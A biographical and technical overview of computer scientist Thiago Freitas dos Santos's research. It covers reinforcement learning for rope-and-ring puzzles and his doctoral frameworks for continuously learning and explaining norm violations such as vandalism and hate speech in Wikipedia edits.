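# Thiago Freitas dos Santos: career and research on learning and explaining norm violations

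## Education, positions and the problem taken up in Barcelona

Thiago Freitas dos Santos is a Brazilian computer scientist who studies how software can learn the rules of an online community from its members. The main work is a doctoral thesis from Barcelona, dated February 2024, on programs that learn from labelled examples which actions a community considers violations of its rules. The programs keep learning as the community's views change, and they show members which features of an action led to its classification. The test case was edits to Wikipedia, whose rules forbid vandalism. Earlier research in Brazil was on robots and on machines that learn by trial and error, and later research in Geneva is on conversations between people and a humanoid robot.

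The name is common in Brazil, so the most reliable way to trace this researcher's papers is by researcher identifier, ORCID 0000-0003-3800-7243. The page *Thiago Freitas dos Santos* in a computer science author index lists twelve papers under that number, the first from 2014 and the latest from October 2025. They include work from Brazil, Barcelona and Geneva.

### São Bernardo do Campo

FAPESP, the São Paulo state research foundation, has funded Thiago Freitas dos Santos. Its public profile of the researcher lists Brazil as the birthplace and Centro Universitário FEI, a university in São Bernardo do Campo, as the affiliation, but doesn't list a first degree or a master's dissertation.

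The earliest paper, *Behavioral Persona for Human-Robot Interaction* (dos Santos, de Castro and colleagues, 2014), already lists the FEI address. It describes how the team created personas for people who interact with robots. A persona is an invented character who represents a group of real users and reminds designers whom they are designing for. At a university open event, 39 people, 10 of them children, did six short tasks with AIBO, Sony's robot dog, while a researcher steered it by remote control. Participants watched it walk past, stroked it so that it dropped a bone, gave it voice commands and judged its dancing. Throughout, they could press a happy or an unhappy face on a phone. A clustering algorithm then sorted them into five groups by age, gender and answers to a ten-item personality questionnaire, and the team used these groups to write its personas. One is Lyanna, 23, an outgoing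 dog lover who finds AIBO cute and would like to play with it again.

Only seven participants reported any discomfort, all when the dog bumped into them. The team compared this with an earlier study of other robots, in which participants let the machines come closer only after five weeks, and concluded that a pet robot puts people more at ease than a humanoid or machine-like one. The evidence for this is weak, because the two studies also differed in their participants and procedures, and visitors who agree to play with a robot dog at an open day are already inclined to like it.

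The master's scholarship began three years later and ran from 1 July 2017 to 28 February 2019, according to FAPESP's record of grant 17/07833-9, *Heuristics and efficient planning for spatial problems*. Paulo Eduardo Santos of FEI was the principal investigator, and the grant was awarded under an agreement with IBM Brasil. It was part of a larger project on puzzles made of rigid objects, flexible strings and holes.

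One of these, the Fisherman's Folly, has a post with a hole in it, a string that runs through the hole, and a ring around the post. Two spheres slide along the string, and two disks are fixed to its ends. The player has to free the ring. The spheres fit through the ring but not the post hole, the disks fit through the post hole but not the ring, and the ring fits through the post hole. A second puzzle, the Rope Ladder, has two posts and takes at least 12 moves. These puzzles are hard for a computer because the string can wind through the same hole again and again, so the number of possible configurations is unlimited. Paulo Santos and Pedro Cabalar, of the University of Corunna, had already described such puzzles in formal logic and written a planner for the simpler one. That planner could not learn, and it could not completely solve the Rope Ladder or a puzzle whose rules change during play.

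dos Santos, Santos and colleagues (2019), in *Heuristics, Answer Set Programming and Markov Decision Process*, replaced the planner with reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually comes to prefer the ones that pay. They wrote each configuration of the puzzle as a list of what passes through what. An action then has three parts: the object that moves, the hole it goes through and the direction. In the Fisherman's Folly, six movable objects, two holes and two directions make 24 combinations. Four of them would send an object through its own hole, which leaves 20 actions.

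The mathematical frame for this is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each such step. The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with one value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. After every move it corrects the entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

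Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the state after the move, $\alpha$ the learning rate (0.2 in these experiments) and $\gamma$ the weight on future rewards (0.9). The reward was 1,000 points for reaching the goal, −1 for an ordinary move and −100 for a move that was physically impossible or changed nothing.

Q-learning alone keeps impossible moves in its table and can try them again in every new state. Leonardo Ferreira and colleagues had combined it with answer set programming, a language in which the programmer writes rules and constraints and a solver finds every set of facts consistent with them. Their algorithm, oASP(MDP), starts with no states. When the agent meets a new state, it tries a random action and records the outcome as a rule that, given this state and this action, exactly one of these next states follows. If an action turns out to be impossible, the algorithm writes a constraint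 that forbids it, either in that state or everywhere. In a state it already knows, the agent chooses by Q-learning.

In the experiments, the rules shrank the agent's set of actions, so it wasted fewer moves on impossible actions and visited more states. On the full Fisherman's Folly, oASP(MDP) visited around 25,000 states, more than any of the three algorithms the team compared it with.

The part that dos Santos and colleagues added cuts the exploration down. Their version, HoASP(MDP), first solves an easier puzzle, in which the string has less freedom to wind or starts out less entangled. It then uses the finished table as a hint $H$ when it chooses a move in the harder one, picking the action with the highest value of

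$$Q(s,a) + \xi H(s,a)^{\beta}$$

where $\xi$ and $\beta$ set how much the hint counts. A small share of moves stays random, so the agent can still discover that a hint is bad. For the Rope Ladder the team also had to write a function that matches states of the easy puzzle to states of the hard one.

Each experiment consisted of 30 trials of 6,000 attempts at the puzzle, with at most 500 moves per attempt. With hints, the agent learned to solve both puzzles sooner. The advantage held when actions went as intended only 80 percent of the time. It is less clear how much the logical rules contributed. The team also tested Q-learning with the same kind of hints but no logical rules, and on the Rope Ladder HoASP(MDP) outperformed it for only about 300 attempts. Most of the speed there seems to come from the hints. However, to get them the agent has to solve the easier puzzle first, and the team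 measured only the effort spent on the harder one.

In the most instructive result, oASP(MDP) found a worse solution than plain Q-learning. The disks could at first pass through the ring but not through the post hole, and after 2,000 attempts the normal rules applied. Q-learning then discarded its table, started again and found the best solution. oASP(MDP), in a run without hints, kept what it had learned. The moves it had learned still reached the goal, and a penalty of one point per extra move was too small to change them. Elsewhere in the same paper, the team lists this retention of old knowledge as one of the algorithm's advantages. A central question of the doctorate is also what a learner should keep when the right answer changes, in that case because people's opinions change.

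The puzzle work first appeared in a paper at a Brazilian conference, *Solving a spatial puzzle using Answer Set Programming* (dos Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2018), which covered only the Fisherman's Folly. Dos Santos, Santos and colleagues (2021) published the full study in *Applied Intelligence*, under the same title as the 2019 preprint.

The scholarship also supported a paper on safety. An agent that learns by trial and error sometimes finds a solution that nobody foresaw, which may be welcome in a game but dangerous elsewhere. Ferreira, dos Santos and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Safety Problems with Ensemble Reinforcement Learning*, proposed ReLeEF, a framework that combines several decision-making methods to give designers finer control over the agent while it continues to learn. They tested it in the AI safety gridworlds, small environments published by Jan Leike and colleagues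 in 2017, each built around one hazard. In one of them, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner from which the agent cannot retrieve it, and the reward does not include a penalty for this. ReLeEF found optimal solutions that were also safe in the environments tested, which leading deep reinforcement learning methods of the time (those built on large neural networks) had not done. Because the designers of these simple environments chose hazards they could specify, success there is weak evidence about hazards that nobody has thought of.

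### Barcelona, Dunedin and Geneva

By April 2021 dos Santos was at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC) in Barcelona, part of Spain's national research council. *Learning for Detecting Norm Violation in Online Communities* (dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer, 2021), the first paper of the doctorate, lists this address. The co-authors, Nardine Osman and Marco Schorlemmer, were the thesis advisers. The title page of the thesis, *A Multi-Scenario Approach to Continuously Learn and Understand the Evolution of Norm Violations* (dos Santos, 2024), is dated 5 February 2024, which may not be the day of the defence. In the thesis, dos Santos thanks the advisers for four years of supervision, which suggests that the work began around the start of 2020.

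During the doctorate, Freitas dos Santos made a research visit to the University of Otago in Dunedin, New Zealand, supervised by Tony Savarimuthu and Stephen Cranefield. Funding came from two European Union projects, WeNet and VALAWAI; two Spanish projects, VAE and Rhymas; and a Catalan government programme for research groups. The doctorate had led to five papers by the month given on the thesis's title page. Two appeared at AAMAS and IJCAI, leading conferences on multi-agent systems and on artificial intelligence, and one in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. A sixth paper, on how people respond to explanations, followed later in 2024.

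Dos Santos's next documented affiliations are the University of Geneva's computer science centre and MIRALab, a laboratory in the same city. Both appear in *Mitigating the Uncanny Valley Effect in Hyper-Realistic Robots* (Kang, dos Santos and colleagues, February 2025), a study of students in conversation with the humanoid robot Nadine. Nadia Magnenat-Thalmann, the last-named author, has the same two affiliations. The paper gives no job titles.

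### The problem of the doctorate

In this research, a norm is a rule of conduct that a community sets for its members, such as Wikipedia's ban on vandalism. A normative system is software that regulates interactions in a community by applying its norms. The system dos Santos has in mind checks every action before the rest of the community sees it. If it classifies an edit as a violation, it blocks the edit, tells the member and shows which words or features counted against it. Otherwise the edit goes through. Members can object in either case, and their objections become new examples for the system to learn from.

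Dos Santos and colleagues start from the observation that members of one community interpret the same norm, such as "no vandalism", in different ways, and that this harms their interactions. The thesis therefore defines a norm violation as an action that the community's members label as breaking a norm. In *A multi-scenario approach to continuously learn and understand norm violations*, dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer (2023) give hate speech as an example of something that people, and programs acting in the community, may understand differently.

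If the software has to match the members' feedback as the truth, it has no basis for judging the members wrong, and a community that tolerates abuse will train its system to treat abuse as acceptable. Members also disagree with one another. The thesis proposes that they could debate a disputed case with the system's explanation in front of them and agree on the label to feed back, but it leaves that process to future work.

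Views also change. The thesis takes the example of a racial slur. As more African Americans join a community and greet each other with the word, it may come to mean something different there, and a system trained on last year's labels would go on blocking it. Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift: a change over time in what the correct label for the same kind of action is. In symbols, let $X$ stand for the features of an action and $y$ for its label, 1 for a violation and 0 for regular behaviour. Drift has occurred between an earlier moment $u$ and a later moment $t$ if the joint distribution of the two has changed:

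$$C_t(X,y) \neq C_u(X,y)$$

That inequality can hold for several reasons. Violations may become more or less frequent, which changes $c(y)$. People may start to write differently, for instance more formally, which changes $c(X \mid y)$, what regular and violating actions look like. Or people may act as before while the community judges the same action differently, which changes $c(y \mid X)$. The thesis addresses this last kind of change, known in the technical literature as "real" drift. It also addresses a related event, the arrival of a type of violation that the community had no category for, such as hate speech against a new target.

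Violations are also rare, making up only around 7 percent of edits in the Wikipedia data. This class imbalance, where one class is much rarer than the other, misleads both the learner and anyone who checks its work. A program that accepted every edit would be right around 93 percent of the time but catch no vandalism.

dos Santos reports that earlier detectors for Wikipedia, Reddit and software-engineering communities could not update themselves continuously. The usual way to train a classifier is on the whole data set at once, and new knowledge then means training again from the beginning, with all the old data still in storage. The doctorate relies on incremental learning, which means updating a trained model as new labelled examples arrive, one by one (online) or in small blocks (mini-batch). In the online case each new example $i$ shifts the model's adjustable numbers, $\theta$, a small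 step in the direction that reduces its error $J$ on that example:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta J(\theta; x^{(i)}, y^{(i)})$$

The factor $\eta$ sets the size of each step. Online updating reacts fastest and doesn't require storing old edits, but a single odd example can skew the model. Mini-batch updating is steadier because it averages over a block of examples, but it has to wait until the block is full. The model is designed to forget old examples because the community may no longer accept their labels.

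Rarity and drift make each other worse. A block of 100 edits will hold about seven violations, and the model must detect from those few that the community has changed its view of what counts as a violation. In a new community, which has hardly any labelled edits at first, the model has even less data to learn from. The thesis addresses these problems with three frameworks built on incremental learning: FeDAL for edits described by a list of features, LaMAL for the text of the edits, and CAL for text with the help of data from other communities.

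## Detecting vandalism from the features of an edit

Deciding whether a Wikipedia edit is vandalism takes judgement, so a program can do little with a written definition of the norm. Dos Santos and colleagues instead trained their programs on labelled examples. Each example pairs a list of numbers describing an edit with a label, either vandalism or regular. Training adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

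The labels came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, where at least three people judged each edit. In the thesis, Freitas dos Santos treats their verdicts as the community's view. But paid annotators may not be Wikipedia editors, so the experiments test whether a program can learn a group's judgement, which may differ from the judgement of the people subject to the norm.

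Each edit has 57 features. Some describe the text, such as the share of alphabetic characters and the number of profane words added or removed. Others record the time of day, the age of the page, the editor's past behaviour and any reversions, in which someone restores an older version of the article.

### From a tree to an ensemble

The first paper of the doctorate, in 2021, used logistic model trees. Such a tree sorts edits by yes-or-no tests on their features. Each branch ends in a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies every feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and turns the sum into a probability of vandalism:

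$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i)}}$$

An engineer can read the tests and weights directly, and the framework showed violators which features of their edit had made it a violation. But the tree was trained on a fixed set of examples, so it could not adapt to members' corrections or to changes in their views.

*Ensemble and Incremental Learning for Norm Violation Detection* (Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer, 2022) replaced the tree with an ensemble, a group of classifiers that vote on each edit, and kept training it as new edits arrived. The thesis develops this approach into FeDAL (Feedback-Driven Adaptive Learning). The work also led to a journal article, *Is this a violation?* (2024).

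### Balancing the data

Accuracy is a misleading measure here. Suppose a community makes 1,300 edits, 100 of them vandalism. A program that accepts every edit is right 1,200 times, or 92 percent of the time, but catches no vandalism. A second program catches 90 of the 100 vandalism edits and wrongly blocks 120 regular ones. It is right 90 percent of the time, so its accuracy is lower even though it catches most of the vandalism.

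Recall, the share of a class's true members that the classifier finds, ranks the two programs correctly. The first has a recall of zero on vandalism, and the second has a recall of 90 percent. But recall can also make a program look better than it is. More than half of the 210 edits that the second program blocked were legitimate.

A single network trained on all 1,300 edits would tend to accept nearly everything, because that is the easiest way to reduce its errors. FeDAL would split the 1,200 regular edits into 12 sets of 100 and add the same 100 vandalism edits to each. Twelve networks would then each train on one balanced set of 200, and a majority vote would classify each new edit. This uses every regular edit, and when one network makes a mistake, the others can outvote it.

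In general, with $|M|$ regular edits and $|P|$ violations, the number of networks is

$$N = \frac{|M|}{|P|}$$

The experiments capped $N$ at 12 to save computing power. If the example had only 50 vandalism edits, the formula would give 24 networks. FeDAL would instead duplicate the vandalism edits to make 100, so 12 networks would again be enough. The networks are small, with 57 inputs and two hidden layers of six and three units.

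### Three ways to train

Freitas dos Santos compared three versions of FeDAL. The mini-batch version collects a block of 512 edits, builds balanced sets from it, trains on them for 128 passes and does not reuse the data for later blocks. It gives extra weight to edits whose labels members have corrected by copying them until they are as numerous as the violations in the block. A typical block holds about 38 violations, so if it contained only two corrections, each would count 19 times. This lets the ensemble react quickly to a new view, but a few determined objectors could also have a lot of influence, and the algorithm does not check whether they represent the community.

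The online version learns from one edit at a time. A violation trains every network, because violations are scarce. A correction trains just over half of them, enough to swing the vote. A regular edit trains only one network, and the networks take turns. FeDAL keeps a window of recent labels and works out from it how many times to repeat each violation. If that number passes a limit, it starts to skip regular edits. It also has to put the features on a common scale without ever having the whole data set, so it updates a running mean $m$ for each feature, where $v_t$ is the new value and $n_t$ the number of edits so far:

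$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{v_t - m_{t-1}}{n_t}$$

In the 2022 paper, Freitas dos Santos and colleagues trained every network on every edit, repeating the training a randomly drawn number of times, which took longer.

The batch version, which is the conventional one, retrains from scratch on all the data and weights new edits 100 times as heavily as old ones.

### What the experiments found

The data set has 32,439 edits, of which 2,394, or about 7 percent, are vandalism. Freitas dos Santos split the edits into tenths, tested on each tenth after training on the other nine, and did this three times, for 30 runs per version.

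No community members took part, so the thesis simulates a change in their views. The ensemble first learns from half of the training edits with their original labels. In the other half, a clustering algorithm sorts the 1,078 vandalism edits into four groups by similarity, and the thesis re-labels the 555 edits in the largest group as "regular". It re-labels the test edits in the same way. Recall on the re-labelled test edits is the share that the ensemble now classifies as regular, so it shows whether the ensemble can change a classification it has already learned.

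| | Batch | Mini-batch | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular recall, before the change | 89.8% | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Vandalism recall, before | 89.1% | 88.7% | 90.4% |
| Regular recall, after the change | 87.4% | 84.6% | 86.1% |
| Vandalism recall, after | 85.4% | 85.4% | 80.7% |
| Recall on re-labelled edits | 86.9% | 85.4% | 92.1% |
| AUC-ROC, before / after | 0.951 / 0.938 | 0.958 / 0.922 | 0.956 / 0.916 |
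| AUC-PR, before / after | 0.670 / 0.669 | 0.735 / 0.572 | 0.721 / 0.537 |

AUC-ROC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen vandalism edit a higher score than a randomly chosen regular one. AUC-PR summarises the trade-off between precision, the share of blocked edits that are vandalism, and recall.

All three versions learned the norm about equally well at first. When the labels changed, they got nearly all the re-labelled edits wrong, then recovered as more examples came in. Batch learning handled the change best, as its AUC-PR hardly changed while that of the other two fell considerably. But its training takes longer with each new block, whereas the other two take a constant time per block.

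Freitas dos Santos checked the differences with a Friedman-Nemenyi test, which ranks the versions in each run and is used to determine whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Before the change, online learning was significantly better on vandalism and mini-batch on regular edits. Afterwards, both batch and mini-batch did better than online learning on vandalism. The 30 runs reuse the same edits, so they aren't independent, and the smaller differences are less reliable than the test results suggest.

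Online learning did significantly better on the re-labelled edits, but a program that accepted every edit would score 100 percent on them. The thesis attributes the advantage partly to a bias towards the regular class. Online learning also missed the most vandalism.

The thesis does not report how many good edits would be wrongly blocked, but the average recall in the table allows a rough estimate. The first test set has 239 vandalism edits and 3,005 regular ones, and the mini-batch version would block about 212 vandalism edits and 258 regular ones. After the change, the test set has 117 vandalism edits and 3,127 regular ones, and the same version would block about 100 and 480. Freitas dos Santos argues that in online communities it may matter more to stop offensive actions than to avoid mistakes about regular ones. That is plausible for hate speech but much less so for ordinary vandalism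 on Wikipedia, which any reader can undo. Blocking nearly five good edits for each bad one would drive contributors away.

Two ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system, support the design. In the first, a single network replaced the ensemble. With mini-batch training, it detected vandalism about as well as the ensemble before the change ($p = 0.53$). After the change, learning the new labels worsened its performance on what it had learned earlier, and the ensemble was significantly better on both vandalism and regular edits. With online training, the single network tended to classify edits as regular, and the ensemble was significantly better on vandalism, both before and after the change, and on the re-labelled edits. With batch training, the single network sometimes performed very badly on regular edits.

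The second ablation replaced copies of violations with SMOTE, a method that generates new examples similar to existing ones. SMOTE made no significant difference before the change, but afterwards it did better than copying on regular and re-labelled edits and worse on vandalism. Some of the violations it generated fell in regions of the data where real violations are rare or absent.

### Which features counted

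To explain a verdict, FeDAL uses LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. LIME makes altered copies of the edit, 1,024 in these experiments, and runs the ensemble on each. It then looks for the simple model $g$ that best imitates the ensemble $f$ on the copies closest to the original edit $x$:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

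Here $L$ measures how poorly $g$ approximates $f$, $\pi_x$ gives nearby copies more weight, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated models. Each feature gets a score, which is positive if the feature pushed the classification towards vandalism. LIME needs only the ensemble's outputs, so it works even though no single formula describes the vote of 12 networks. It also divides continuous features into ranges, so an editor could learn, for instance, that the share of alphabetic characters in the text was above 0.8.

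Freitas dos Santos added up the LIME scores over all the vandalism edits in the test set. Under batch learning, one of the most important features was NEXT_COMMENT_VAND, which records whether the following comment is about vandalism. Before the labels changed, a value of 1 counted towards vandalism, but afterwards it counted against it and a value of 0 counted towards it. HASH_REVERTED, which records whether the content was reverted, mattered much less after the change. LIME had correctly identified what the ensemble learned, since these shifts match the data, in which 97.5 percent of the re-labelled edits had NEXT_COMMENT_VAND and 96.7 percent had HASH_REVERTED.

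It also exposed two problems with the experiment. First, the system is meant to check an edit before anyone else sees it, when there is no following comment and nobody has reverted anything. A live version would have to do without these features, and its recall would probably be lower. Second, the simulated change of view declares acceptable a group of edits that, according to their features, people had almost always reverted and linked to vandalism. If a community really came to accept such edits, its members would stop reverting them, and the features would change along with the labels. The experiment changed only the labels, so the ensemble could largely adapt by reversing how it interprets one or two features.

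The explanations also depend on how the ensemble was trained. Before the change, the summed scores of most features were around 15 to 20 under batch and mini-batch learning but only about 5 under online learning. Many features each contributed a little under online learning, so an editor would have to alter many things to comply. Two communities with the same data and similar error rates could therefore give their members different reasons for the same decision. Some reasons are also of little use to an editor, such as HIST_REP_COUNTRY, a top feature that measures past behaviour and, judging by its name, does so by country.

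### Why the system should explain itself

Freitas dos Santos argues that a normative system should explain its decisions to its members because they are the ones who correct it. A member who knows which features led to a block can say what is wrong with the decision. Explanations also let engineers catch a model that relies on the wrong features, such as the two above, and let a community follow how its view of what counts as a violation changes.

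This feedback loop is only partly built. The thesis leaves debate among members to future work. That debate would guard against the few determined objectors, because the system would change a label only once members agreed. The experiments skip this step because their simulated feedback is unanimous.

### Written rules as an alternative

*Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) starts from written rules. Its program supervises an agent that learns by trial and error, here a simulated taxi. The program uses answer set programming, the rule language from dos Santos's puzzle research, extended with obligations and prohibitions. One rule makes a hurricane count as an emergency, another requires the taxi to be somewhere safe in an emergency, and a third requires it to take its passenger to the destination. For each possible move, the program derives which obligations the taxi would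 break, and allows only the moves that break the fewest. If several remain and all break something, it compares the values behind the broken rules, ranking safety above duty.

Suppose a passenger asks to go east and the taxi drives west. The program can output its reasons: there is a hurricane, the shelter is a safe place and lies to the west, and driving east would serve duty but oppose safety. The program used these same reasons to make the decision. LIME, by contrast, only approximates how a classifier behaves, and the features it lists may not be reasons that anyone in the community would accept.

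Somebody has to write the rules and supply the facts. It is easy to establish whether there is a hurricane in a simulation, but Wikipedia's members disagree about whether an edit is vandalism, and a rule that forbids vandalism does not help to settle this. Following rules can also make an agent worse at its task. With the supervisor, the taxi delivered its passenger in 55 percent of episodes, against 98 percent without it, partly because it ran out of time while it waited in safe places. Neufeld and van Berkel tested only this one small simulated world. For a community like Wikipedia, written rules look more useful for deciding what follows from a violation, after a learned classifier has judged the edit.

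### Violations that a yes-or-no label cannot tell apart

How to respond to a norm violation depends on why someone committed it. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that detecting violations is not enough, because people and programs sometimes break norms on purpose and for good reasons. They separate unintentional violations from four kinds of disobedience. A driverless taxi that speeds to save time commits a direct violation. If it speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency, it has a justified exception. A car that always speeds because its owner wants to show off wealth is trolling. In their content moderation example of civil disobedience, activists who want to change a platform's rule against showing female nipples openly post images of breastfeeding and breast self-examination, and accept being banned for it.

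Slavkovik and colleagues would have the institution treat each case differently. It punishes direct violations and waives the penalty for exceptions. It also punishes civil disobedience, but records it as a sign that the rule may need reform. It punishes trolls and gives them no say in reform. To tell the cases apart, it considers whether the violator acted openly, what argument they offer and whether they accept the penalty.

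FeDAL records none of this. Its label is 0 or 1, and although an editor's comment is the obvious place to state a reason, the thesis's two example features for comments both measure length. Exceptions are the most serious difficulty. If members agree that an edit broke the norm for a good reason, they can only correct its label to regular, and the ensemble then learns to accept similar edits made without a good reason. Slavkovik and colleagues avoid this by keeping the breach on record and waiving only the penalty. FeDAL handles protest slightly better, since members who side with activists can re-label the activists' posts, but until they do, it treats activists and trolls alike.

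The four-way scheme has not yet been implemented, and it assumes that another method can reliably detect the violation, which is the task FeDAL attempts. It also relies heavily on what violators say about themselves, so it would classify a troll who posts a plausible manifesto and accepts the ban as a protester.

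## Detecting hate speech from text and from other communities' data

FeDAL's 57 features can show that an edit is probably vandalism, but not whether it is racist abuse or ordinary swearing. A count of profane words leaves out whom they attack, which is usually clear from the text. Freitas dos Santos therefore built two more frameworks, LaMAL and CAL, which work directly on the sentences of an edit. The experiments with both cover only one norm, Wikipedia's ban on hate speech, which the thesis treats as part of the ban on vandalism.

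The existing labels recorded only whether an edit was vandalism. Freitas dos Santos went through the vandalism edits, found hate speech in 639 of them and sorted those 639 into six classes: Sexual Harassment (233 edits), Insult and Ableism (212), Swear (126), LGBTQIA+ Attack (109), Misogyny (56) and Racism (32). The class counts add up to more than 639 because one edit can belong to several classes.

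One researcher thus stood in for the whole community. Freitas dos Santos defends this in the thesis by arguing that the frameworks should adapt to any view, whether one moderator's or many members'. This is a reasonable way to test whether a program can learn a given set of labels. But one annotator is likely to be more consistent than a community whose members disagree, so the task was probably easier than a real one. He also corrected misspelled insults by hand, which a live system would have to do automatically, since people misspell insults on purpose to get past filters.

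### LaMAL: one language model for all classes

LaMAL (Language Model Adaptive Learning) starts from a pre-trained language model, a neural network already trained on large amounts of text. A mechanism called attention calculates how strongly each word in a sentence relates to the others, which helps the model distinguish a river bank from a bank that lends money. To adapt the model, engineers add a small output layer, the classification head, and train it on the community's labelled edits. Because the model already represents general English, adapting it takes fewer labelled examples than training a network from scratch.

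The thesis compares two such models, RoBERTa (about 125 million parameters) and DistilBERT (about 66 million). Both are too large to update after every edit, so LaMAL uses only mini-batches. It also handles class imbalance without an ensemble. For yes-or-no decisions, it leaves out some of the regular edits in each block, and for decisions among the six classes, it duplicates examples of the rare ones.

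In the yes-or-no experiment, the models classified 639 hateful edits and 30,045 regular ones. Freitas dos Santos used two rounds of five-fold cross-validation, for ten runs in total, where the FeDAL experiments had used three rounds of ten folds. DistilBERT found 93.3 percent of the hate speech and RoBERTa 88.1 percent, and both correctly classified more than 99 percent of regular edits. The difference in recall was only just significant ($p = 0.041$). In their 2023 journal article, dos Santos and colleagues had reported similar recall, 92.2 and 87.4 percent, but no significant difference ($p = 0.63$). DistilBERT has a clearer advantage in speed, since it trained in about half the time.

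At these rates, DistilBERT would block about 596 hateful edits and 198 regular ones in the whole data set. Three in four blocked edits would be hateful, whereas fewer than half of the edits that FeDAL blocked would be vandalism. However, LaMAL had an easier task because its data left out the 1,755 vandalism edits without hate speech, which include many of the edits that would be hardest to classify.

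The second experiment used only the hateful edits, and the models predicted which classes each belonged to. Recall ranged from 58 percent, for DistilBERT on Misogyny, to 89 percent, for RoBERTa on LGBTQIA+ Attack. The two models differed significantly only on Misogyny, where RoBERTa's recall was 72 percent. The figures for the rare classes are unreliable. There were only 32 racist edits, so each test set holds six or seven, and one missed edit lowers recall by about 15 percentage points.

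LaMAL has one output for each class in a list fixed in advance, so it cannot handle a new kind of violation. Freitas dos Santos also had too few examples of hate speech to test how LaMAL responds when a community changes its view.

### CAL: one adapter for each class

*Cross-community Adapter Learning (CAL) to Understand the Evolving Meanings of Norm Violation* (Freitas dos Santos, Cranefield and colleagues, 2023) addresses both the fixed list of classes and the shortage of examples. Its co-authors include both researchers who supervised the visit to Otago.

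An adapter is a small network inserted between a language model's layers, usually with about 3 percent as many adjustable numbers as the full model. It compresses its input, here to a sixteenth of the original width, transforms it and expands it again. Training changes only the adapter and leaves the language model, here DistilBERT, fixed. Each class of violation has its own adapter, so training on misogyny doesn't change the racism adapter. The experiments ran on a graphics card with 4 GB of memory, which a small community could afford.

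For each class $v$, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It takes the edits that belong to $v$ and draws an equal number at random from the other violations. Together they form a balanced block, which in the experiments should hold 256 edits.
2. If the block is too small, CAL makes extra examples by replacing words with synonyms or deleting words at random. Members then relabel the altered sentences, because the change may have removed the violation. For a new class, the originals are edits that members have labelled. For an existing class, they are edits that the previous version of the adapter flagged.
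3. If $v$ has no adapter yet, CAL creates one. Otherwise it loads the existing adapter, which may come from another community or from an earlier period in the same one.
4. It trains the adapter on the block, in the experiments for 12 passes.
5. It calculates how relevant each word is to the adapter's decisions.

The Racism adapter's counterexamples are also violations, so it learns to tell racism from other abuse but not from ordinary writing. The Wikipedia test data also contained no ordinary edits. As tested, CAL would need a yes-or-no classifier such as LaMAL's to find the hate speech first.

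### How Integrated Gradients scores words

Instead of LIME, LaMAL and CAL use Integrated Gradients, a method that looks inside the model and scores how much each word of a sentence contributed to its output:

$$r(x_i) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \odot \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial M\left(\bar{x} + \frac{k}{m}(x - \bar{x})\right)}{\partial x_i} \times \frac{1}{m}$$

Here $x$ is the sentence and $x_i$ is the list of numbers that represents its $i$-th word. The baseline $\bar{x}$ is an empty input in which all numbers are zero, and $M$ is the model's output for the class in question. The fraction with $\partial$ is a gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the numbers for word $i$ changed slightly. The method calculates this gradient at $m$ points on a straight line from the baseline to the sentence, averages the results and multiplies them, number by number ($\odot$), by the difference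 between the word and its baseline. As with LIME, a positive score means that the word counts towards the class.

Suppose a gardening forum bans advertising, and a member writes "Buy my tomatoes". For simplicity, let a single number represent each word, with 2 for "buy", and let $m$ be 4. If the gradients for "buy" at the four points are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, their average is 0.2 and the word scores $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$. If "my" scores 0.1 and "tomatoes" −0.1, the three scores add up to 0.4, which is roughly how far the sentence raises the model's output above the baseline, for instance from 0.3 to 0.7. The forum could then show the member that "buy" was the main reason for the block.

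CAL adds up a word's scores over all its occurrences to get what the 2023 paper calls a global relevance score. If "buy" appears in three posts with scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, its total is 0.9. If the adapter is then trained on a forum where members often ask where to buy seeds, the same three occurrences might score 0.1, 0 and −0.2, for a total of −0.1. The drop would show that "buy" no longer counts as a sign of advertising.

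These totals favour common words, since a word that scores only 0.01 each time reaches 2.0 if it occurs 200 times. The thesis renames them "sum of relevance scores" and says they summarise explanations of single edits and do not explain the model as a whole. They can still reveal mistakes, as with the class Swear, where the 20 highest-scoring words in LaMAL included "307" and "s", which have nothing to do with swearing.

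### What the borrowed data added

Freitas dos Santos and colleagues used three public data sets. A software-engineering community on the messaging service Slack supplied 349 examples of swearing. ConvAbuse, a collection of abuse that people directed at chatbots, supplied 273 insults and 456 cases of sexual harassment. The third set, which people and machine-learning models wrote together, supplied 512 examples each of racism, misogyny and attacks on LGBTQIA+ people. Only the first comes from a community in the ordinary sense, though the paper calls all three communities. The experiment therefore tests borrowing labelled data better than it tests moving between communities with different norms.

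The team trained adapters on the borrowed (source) data alone, on Wikipedia edits alone, and on the source data followed by Wikipedia edits. It tested all of them on Wikipedia, again with 2x5-fold cross-validation. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The $p$-value is for the difference between training on Wikipedia edits alone and training on the source data first.

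| Class | Wikipedia edits | Source only | Wikipedia only | Source, then Wikipedia | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swear | 126 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.027 |
| Insult and Ableism | 212 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.002 |
| Sexual Harassment | 233 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.083 |
| Racism | 32 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.084 |
| LGBTQIA+ Attack | 109 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.002 |
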